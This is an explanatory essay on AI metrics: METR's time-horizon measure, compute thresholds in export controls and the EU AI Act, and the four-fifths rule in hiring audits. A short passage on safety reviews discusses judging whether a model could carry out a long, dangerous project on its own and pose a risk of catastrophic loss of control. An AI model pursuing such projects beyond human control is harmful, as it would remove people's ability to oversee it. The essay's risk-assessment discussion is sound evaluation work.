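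METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that a model's 50% time horizon can fall even when the model does better on easy tasks and no worse on the rest. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Removing them made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

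A few tasks can also change the result substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from a small group of machine-learning problems on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Leaked answers could explain this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the model is unusually good at problems of this type.

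METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Adding more long tasks is the obvious remedy, but somebody has to design each one and pay skilled people to spend days on it. One commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post about the benchmark, estimated that the existing, incomplete set of timings took several researcher-years. The same commenter argued that longer tasks would also be less valid, because few jobs that take a person more than 16 hours are self-contained. An engineer on a two-week project normally asks colleagues questions and changes the plan along the way.

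### The human timings

The horizon is only as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Guesses are common among the long tasks that now matter most. In the 228-task suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

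These errors probably exaggerate the longest horizons. If many task lengths are wrong at random, the tasks that appear longest will tend to be ones whose length METR overestimated. METR estimated that correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%.

The treatment of failures has the opposite effect. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer groups of tasks, and METR ignored the times of the failed attempts. If slow workers are more likely to give up, the remaining times will understate how long the tasks take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor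 of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the reanalysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but does not change the slope of the trend. Even if all the horizons in the original study were ten times too long, models would reach any given length only 3.3 doublings later, or less than two years at the original pace. Errors that grow with task length would affect the trend more. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced one such error by giving harder tasks to stronger people.

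The time horizon also depends heavily on whom METR times. In a small experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates were in line with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A task rated at two hours might therefore take an experienced insider between 7 and 24 minutes. METR advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in that time.

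### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions. To see whether this mattered, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that changes while the model works. At any given length, models did worse on the messier tasks. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves, which supports the trend more than any particular time-horizon estimate. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison left out the messiest kinds of work.

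Automatic marking is itself a serious limitation. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but the people who maintain a project also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. Maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR also reports that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole of the work.

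In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. The method also works badly in some fields. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that the time humans need for a task predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks. It also cites METR's finding that human time predicted success poorly on questions about videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues with a similar result for a broad range of economic tasks. If long tasks in a field are hardly harder for a model than short ones, the model's horizon there means very little.

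The recent acceleration may be even narrower. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. METR's November update therefore included work that needs judgment. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

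Naam (2026) makes a harsher comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. Forecasters had extended METR's measurements to newer models by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons. For the same models, these converted 80% horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. By September 2026, the converted figure for the best models was 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

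This is strong evidence against using the extrapolated figures to predict what models can do inside a company, but weaker evidence against METR's own measurements, because the long horizons in the comparison come from a conversion. Part of the gap may also come from whose working time is used to rate the tasks. If OpenAI rates a task by how long its own staff would need, and outsiders need 5 to 18 times as long, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about twofold to sevenfold. It is harder to explain in this way Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted, because the choice of people timed should affect the level of the horizon, not its growth.

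### Forecasts and safety reviews

International assessments of AI safety have cited the time horizon, and it has had at least as much influence through the press and public campaigns. Nguyen and Fithian describe the time-horizon graph as a key source of guidance on the speed of AI progress. They say it helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. The New York Times compared the trend to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

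Forecasters use the time horizon because a trend in hours is easy to extend. Kwa and colleagues predicted that, if the trend held, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

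Others use the horizon to predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, compared a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025 with 185 days in 2024 when revising a forecast. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post from 2026, took the recent pace as a sign that AGI might be only three years away. A forecaster who uses the horizon this way has to assume that progress on tidy software tasks will carry over to work in general, and the evidence for that is mixed.

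Time horizons are also specific enough to check a forecast against, which would be hard to do with a vaguer measure of "intelligence". *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, included a curve on which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. When METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called the result strong evidence against the curve.

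METR uses the time horizon in safety reviews to help judge whether a model could carry out a long and dangerous project on its own. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before their release. For GPT-5, it considered whether the model or its near successors posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control.

A short 50% horizon is reassuring in such a review, but horizons at lower success rates are more relevant, because a dangerous project that succeeds one time in ten may still be unacceptable. In the earlier example, the model with a 60-minute horizon has a 10% chance of completing a task of nearly 13 hours. The upper end of the error range also matters more to a safety reviewer than the central estimate. For Opus 4.6 that upper end was 66 hours, so the measurement alone couldn't rule out a 50% chance of the model completing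 a task that takes a working week.

### How people read the graph

METR warns on its website against several misreadings of its time horizons, and popular accounts contain most of them. The Natural20 newsletter article *The scariest chart in AI* said that Opus 4.5 could "reliably complete" tasks that took experts over five hours, but that figure was for a 50% success rate. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is even larger for Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was only a little over one hour.

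The same article described the 14.5-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 as nearly two days of expert labour "replaced in a single AI session", and treated the upper limit of the confidence interval, 98 hours, as further evidence of the model's power. The wide interval reflects how little METR could tell about the model from so few long tasks. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs or do what an experienced employee does in a day. Nor does it mean that a model works unaided for eight hours, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

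A subtler mistake is to treat a doubling of the horizon as a doubling of ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as "getting twice as good" about every seven months. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether equal steps on the graph represent equal progress. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models had solved it, then compared it with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length overall, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and their direct estimates of ability, once rescaled, almost matched METR's graph. But they see no reason to assume the relationship between task length and difficulty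 will stay the same for tasks longer than any yet measured.

METR's defenders can reasonably answer that every measure of AI gets misread and that this one at least has units people understand. Cotra calls it the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), describes human time as a "common currency" for comparing very different tasks, and takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. Few people outside the field could say what a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index means, but an official who hears "five hours of a new contractor's programming, about half the time" can ask sensible questions, such as how good the contractor's work was.

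## Computing-power thresholds in export controls and AI law

Unlike exams, votes and time horizons, a computing-power threshold doesn't require a finished model to test. It applies to the speed of a machine or the amount of calculation that goes into a model, and an engineer can work out either from specifications and plans. Governments regulated computers this way long before modern AI, and problems with the older rules have recurred with the newer ones.

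### Rating computers for export

From the early 1990s, US officials decided which computers needed an export licence using a measure called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter took each processor's maximum speed from its specifications and adjusted it for the length of the numbers the processor worked on. A processor that did 500 million operations a second on 64-bit numbers scored 500, and one that did the same on 32-bit numbers scored 333. A second processor sharing the same memory added 75% of its own score, so a machine with two of the 64-bit processors scored 875.

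Ordinary computers improved so fast that export limits soon applied to them. In 1996 the limit for sales to military buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia was 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Three years later Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, exceeded it, and Apple ran a television advertisement showing the machine surrounded by tanks. Officials raised the limit repeatedly, to 190,000 MTOPS by 2002.

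In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audited the federal government for Congress, reported that MTOPS was outdated and the controls were ineffective. One reason was that a buyer could link many ordinary computers, each well below the limit, into a cluster as powerful as a controlled machine. MTOPS also ignored how fast a computer ran real programs, which often depends on how quickly data reaches the processors.

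The government still kept the measure for more than five years and raised the limit twice more. Congress had written MTOPS into a 1997 law on computer sales, and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, used the same unit. In April 2006 the US replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts only calculations on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. The new measure suited scientific computing better but was still a theoretical maximum.

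The AI chip controls that the US introduced in October 2022 relied on a similar calculation. Officials multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits, and set a limit of 4,800. Nvidia's A100 chip does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992. The rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second.

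A year later, officials dropped the data-transfer condition and added limits on performance per square millimetre of chip. Nvidia then designed the H20. The performance limit for a chip of its density was 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368. It also had faster memory than Nvidia's banned H100, which made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 anyway, partly because of its memory, but began allowing sales again a few months later. The H20 is an unusually clear case of Goodhart's law because Nvidia cut only the features that officials measured.

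### How to estimate training compute

AI laws mostly count the total computation used to train a model, which engineers call "training compute" and measure in FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. On that comparison, export controls limit the car's top speed.

For a language model, the usual estimate is

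C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in its training text. To process a token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much calculation, or 4 FLOP.

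Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the compute estimate should use 37 billion. The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

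Llama used more than 11 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3 but did not score higher on most tests. DeepSeek reported scores on the MMLU exam of 88.5% for V3 and 88.6% for Llama. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, V3 led by 59.1% to 51.1%. The EU threshold falls between the two models, so V3 is on the side with fewer duties despite its higher science score.

An engineer can also estimate compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one A100 running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 chip-weeks at that speed. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40% of full speed, a developer would need 10,000 A100s for about 13 weeks, which would cost around €45 million at €2 per chip-hour. The European Commission's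 *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise puts the cost of such a model at tens of millions of euros.

Neither method is exact, and there is no standard way to count compute. Heim and Koessler think this matters little, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 50% overestimate equals only three or four months of growth. The error matters more to a company whose model is close to the threshold.

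### Where 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ came from

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe how they protected the models from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The order gave no reason for choosing 10²⁶. The threshold was about five times the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, probably the largest model then available, so it would have covered only the next generation of models. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a specialised model could be dangerous at a far smaller size.

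President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. The first publicly released models thought to exceed 10²⁶ came out the following month.

The 10²⁶ threshold remained in use after the order ended. California's legislature had already used it in Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which imposes lighter duties but uses the same threshold.

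The EU's Council and Parliament agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 and set the threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. According to the Commission's 2024 questions and answers, the aim was to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were making. GPT-4 was above the threshold, and almost every other model was below it.

| Rule | Line | Main duties above the line | Status |
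|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Notify the government, share test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and a cost above $100 million | Safety plan, audits, means of shutting the model down | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | Took effect January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety plan, report serious incidents | Signed December 2025 |
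| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce risks, report incidents, protect the model | Duties began August 2025 |
| EU guidelines, "general-purpose" | 10²³ | Documentation, copyright policy | Duties began August 2025 |

Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's line for systemic risk and below every American line in the table.

Both numbers are round powers of ten, and neither marks a point at which models are known to become dangerous. Heim and Koessler stress how uncertain the risk is at any given level of compute. The negotiators first decided which models they wanted to cover, then picked a number that separated them from the others. This is a reasonable way to set a threshold at a particular time, but the threshold may no longer separate the intended models from the others when models change.

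The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold, treating a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission had proposed a smaller figure in a public consultation, but raised it because the models between the two figures were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

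The guidelines justify 10²³ as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the 6ND formula, such a model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. A billion-parameter model trained on fewer tokens would fall below the threshold, although a recital of the Act mentions a billion parameters as a sign of generality.

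### Compute as a first filter

The strongest argument for compute thresholds is that developers know roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts, because they have to reserve chips and money months ahead. Regulators can therefore prepare before the model exists. They can't do this with exam scores or user counts, which are available only after training.

Compute is also harder to dispute than "dangerous capabilities", because it is a single number that a cloud company renting out the chips can confirm without learning how the model works. Because compute is proportional to cost, a high threshold automatically exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can't easily get under the threshold by cheating, since using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model. Nvidia, by contrast, could get under an export-control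 threshold by selling a slightly slower chip and still keep its customers.

The argument that compute indicates danger has several steps. Research on scaling laws has found that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute rises. As error falls, performance on practical tasks usually improves, though less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which scored close to zero on arithmetic at small sizes and then improved suddenly at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Greater ability allows greater harm, because a model that writes better software can also write better malware, and more people will rely on it. Each step is plausible, but each makes compute a less accurate measure of danger. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm.

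They therefore want regulators to use the computing-power threshold only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold should get a closer look, and evaluations of the model itself should determine which precautions it needs. This interpretation of the threshold is a much weaker claim than "models above the line are dangerous", so it needs much less evidence to be valid. Passing many harmless models on to the next stage may only create some paperwork. Missing a dangerous model does more damage, because nobody is then obliged to examine it.

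Article 51 of the EU AI Act places a model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, and can argue at the same time that its model is an exception.

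The developer has to meet the extra duties while the Commission considers the challenge. To succeed, the developer normally has to show that its model is less capable than the leading models. It generally can't win by pointing to its safety measures, because, as the Commission explains in its answers to companies, precautions reduce a risk but the model still presents one.

### What the count leaves out

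When EU negotiators chose their threshold, pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 90% to 99% of all training compute. More compute meant a larger model trained on more text, and usually a better one. Epoch AI argues, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, that this link between compute and quality has been weakening. The rules cover DeepMind's parent company, so it has an interest in the question, but the article's examples are easy to check.

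Reasoning training is a later stage that trains a model to solve problems step by step. OpenAI's o1 was probably based on GPT-4o, and its reasoning training probably added less than 10% to the training compute. With that training and more time to work on each answer, the score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA's hardest set and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems. A simple sum of FLOP counts both kinds of training equally, although Epoch estimates that the same amount of extra pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

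DeepSeek's R1-Zero, built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, improved from 10% to 71% on a school mathematics contest after reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Adding that compute to V3's total gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning typically added only about 1%. This advice was sensible but soon became outdated. The EU chose a broader count that includes compute used for later training and for generating some synthetic data (training material produced by other models). Epoch found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. If so, the EU's total will again be large for reasoning models, even if it still gives each FLOP of reasoning training too little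 weight.

Compute is harder to count when a developer uses distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The student learns much more per FLOP than it would from text alone. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. The Commission's rules count the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data isn't public, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. A student could therefore gain most of the abilities of a teacher trained with far more than 10²⁵ FLOP while staying below that threshold.

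The rules for companies that modify someone else's model have a similar gap. As a rough guide, the Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Reasoning training on the scale of R1-Zero's would use about a fifth of the original compute, which is below that threshold. The Commission says that few modifications currently reach a third and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

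Training compute also doesn't measure the capabilities a model gains after training. Users can give a model more computing time to work on a problem, or connect it to a web browser and programming tools. Epoch cites Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude models much better at programming, largely by giving them tools. A model that is fairly harmless in a chat window could be dangerous with an hour of computing time and network access.

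Developers of unusually narrow models have the opposite complaint. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. It meets the test for a general-purpose model because it produces text and used enough compute, but the guidelines exclude it because it can only transcribe. They make the same exception for models that only read text aloud or sharpen images, and they allow the reverse exception for a versatile model below the compute threshold. The Commission can therefore correct obvious mistakes that come to its attention.

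### Whether the number should go up or down

Critics of the EU threshold often call it outdated without saying whether it should be raised or lowered. Both positions have good arguments, which come from different ideas about what the threshold measures.

If a compute threshold is meant to catch any model as capable as the ones that worried lawmakers in 2023, it should fall over time, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that these improvements are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, the three years from December 2023 bring four doublings, or a factor of 16, so a developer could now match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

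If the aim is instead to catch the most advanced models of the day, the threshold should rise. If the compute used for those models kept growing fourfold a year, it would have risen by a factor of 64 over the same period. A threshold in the same relative position would now be about 6 × 10²⁶, which differs from the first answer by a factor of a thousand.

The EU AI Act gives reasons both for and against raising its computing-power threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports a higher threshold as those models improve. But it defines systemic risk partly by possible harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and a model doesn't become less harmful because a competitor has built a better one. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, says that the threshold should change with algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware,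 but not whether it should rise or fall.

Heim and Koessler give further reasons to raise or lower a threshold. Experience might show that models just above it are fairly harmless, or that society has learned to defend itself against them, in which case raising it would save everyone work. Cheaper computing would also be a reason to raise it, because more small companies would cross a fixed threshold. A reason to lower it is that more people may be willing to misuse a model than regulators assumed.

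### The EU threshold since 2023

By February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) was already summarising the argument that efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning undermined the threshold.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission called training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It was explaining the lower threshold of 10²³, but the reasoning also applies to the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission still considered compute the most suitable approach available, because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It promised to keep looking for other criteria and said in a footnote that it might use benchmarks in future.

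That same month, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The two governments were concerned more with industrial policy than with measurement, though a better-placed threshold might have satisfied both them and the experts. The Commission planned to brief member states in September.

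In October 2025 the Commission's research service published *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, in which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews of the threshold. Heim, a leading defender of compute thresholds, was a co-author, and so was also telling the Commission that this one would need frequent maintenance.

The Commission can change the figure without a new law. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires it to amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission drafts a delegated act itself, and the act takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. Changing the threshold should therefore be much easier than changing MTOPS, which involved Congress and some thirty other governments.

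Even so, the Commission hadn't changed the threshold by the spring of 2026. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, the Commission's answers to companies still gave the threshold as "currently 10^25", and Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to updating it. An amendment would change the wording of Article 51, and *Article 51*, an unofficial reference page that compares its text with the EU's legal database, describes the provision as unchanged since adoption.

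The number of models above the threshold has grown. When negotiators agreed on 10²⁵, GPT-4 was probably the only released model above it, and Google had announced Gemini Ultra that week. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a compliance newsletter's second-hand summary, also reported more than 30 for May 2026, but the true number is probably higher. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. Many models above the threshold are well behind the leaders, so the presumption that they match the most advanced models is wrong more often than in 2023.

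### Designating models on other grounds

The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk category when its compute is below 10²⁵, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the quality and size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, how independently the model can act, and which tools it can use. Another criterion is reach, with a high impact on the market presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

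A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons. Several of the criteria cover factors that a FLOP count doesn't measure, so a distilled model with good tools and millions of users could qualify even if it were far below the threshold.

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, one of the expert studies for the Commission, Vanschoren (2025) argues that even a good measure of capability wouldn't be enough. A model with middling general scores might still help someone plan a cyberattack, and a very capable one might reliably refuse. Vanschoren proposes two triggers, one for capability and one for results on safety tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Developers would run the expensive tests only on models that were already fairly capable or meant for high-risk work. Many of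 the safety tests are immature and use questions that other models wrote, so they would first have to pass the kind of scrutiny that MMLU went without for years.

There is little sign that the European Commission has used its power to designate systemic-risk models. Its *General FAQ* describes the designation process but doesn't name any model designated that way. The internal note from February 2026 reportedly gave low priority to further work on the systemic-risk criteria, while the compute threshold was due for review. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, so any designation should eventually appear there.

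The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, but it has not used this power. Without a designation, it doesn't expect the developer of such a model to notify it or follow the safety and security rules. The threshold was meant to be one way of identifying models with systemic risk, but companies will mostly decide whether they have duties by estimating training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

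### Enforcement from August 2026

The systemic-risk duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose penalties until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information and access to models for its own tests, order a developer to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

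The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's preferred first step, with formal powers held in reserve. The Office had already held such discussions for a year. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests followed on 24 August.

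Models above the threshold that were on the EU market before August 2025 have longer to comply, until August 2027. The Commission counts all versions a company develops from the same pre-training run as one model, because it has found no better way to separate one model from another. A company could therefore give a base model from early 2025 extensive reasoning training and release it under a new name in late 2026, and the 2027 deadline might still apply.

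## The four-fifths rule in audits of hiring software

Defenders of computing-power thresholds treat them as a first filter, to be followed by a closer look at the model. American regulators adopted the four-fifths rule for hiring in 1978 as a similar first filter, to be followed by a study of whether the hiring test was valid. AI developers and New York City later began using the calculation, mostly without the validity study.

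### A rule of thumb for enforcement staff

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a hiring requirement can break this law even if the employer doesn't intend to discriminate. The requirement is unlawful if it screens out one group disproportionately and the employer can't justify it by the needs of the job. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact.

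Officials then had to decide which differences were large enough to pursue. *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009) traces the 80% threshold to a panel of 32 professionals that a California employment commission assembled in 1971. According to notes on the rule at Portland State University, the panel avoided statistical tests because many of the people enforcing employment law might not understand them. That explains why the panel wanted simple arithmetic, but not why it chose 80% over 75% or 90%.

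Federal agencies issued two rival sets of guidelines in 1976. In August 1978, four agencies agreed on a common text, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers. Under the Guidelines, agencies divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. They generally treat a result below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group (EEOC, 2024).

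An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must normally show that the procedure is valid. The Guidelines accept evidence of criterion, content or construct validity, the same three kinds that Cronbach and Meehl described. An employer whose procedure has no adverse impact doesn't have to validate it, so a test can be acceptable to the agencies even if it doesn't help the employer choose better workers.

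In March 1979 the agencies explained the method in the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*. Suppose an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the other three rates by the highest gives 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians.

The agencies called the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb" and said it was neither a legal definition nor permission for up to 20% discrimination. In one of their examples of when to depart from it, a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so their ratio is 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is very large and Hispanic people are two and a half times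 as likely to be disqualified.

In another example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 black applicants. The ratio of black to white selection rates is 0.75, but hiring one more black applicant in place of a white one would make the black rate higher, so the agencies would not assume adverse impact without other evidence. This caution is sensible because, even if every applicant in groups of those sizes had the same 20% chance of a job, the black applicants' rate would still fall below four-fifths of the white rate about one time in three.

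### Three pairs of rates

A ratio can distort a difference when selection rates are very high or very low. The table applies the 0.8 cut-off first to selection rates and then to rejection rates, dividing the lower rate by the higher one each time.

| Selection rates | Gap | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 45% | 15 points | 0.75, fails | 0.73, fails |
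| 2% and 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.75, fails | 0.99, passes |
| 90% and 73% | 17 points | 0.81, passes | 0.37, fails |

The rule allows a gap of up to a fifth of the highest group's selection rate. That is 18 percentage points when the highest rate is 90%, but only 0.4 percentage points when it is 2%. Selection rates in hiring software are often low because an employer may get thousands of applications for a few jobs.

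In the second row, two groups of 1,000 applicants would get 20 jobs and 15 jobs. That employer fails the rule, though luck alone would produce a gap that large about two times in five. The employer in the third row passes, though members of the second group are 2.7 times as likely to be rejected, and luck would produce that gap well under one time in a hundred, even with only 100 applicants in each group.

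The better way to calculate the ratio depends on the case. Comparing selection rates shows how much harder it is for one group to get a scarce job, and a difference between 2% and 1.5% is serious if it persists. Rejection rates are more informative for a background check that nearly everyone passes, which is why the agencies looked at them in the arrest-record example.

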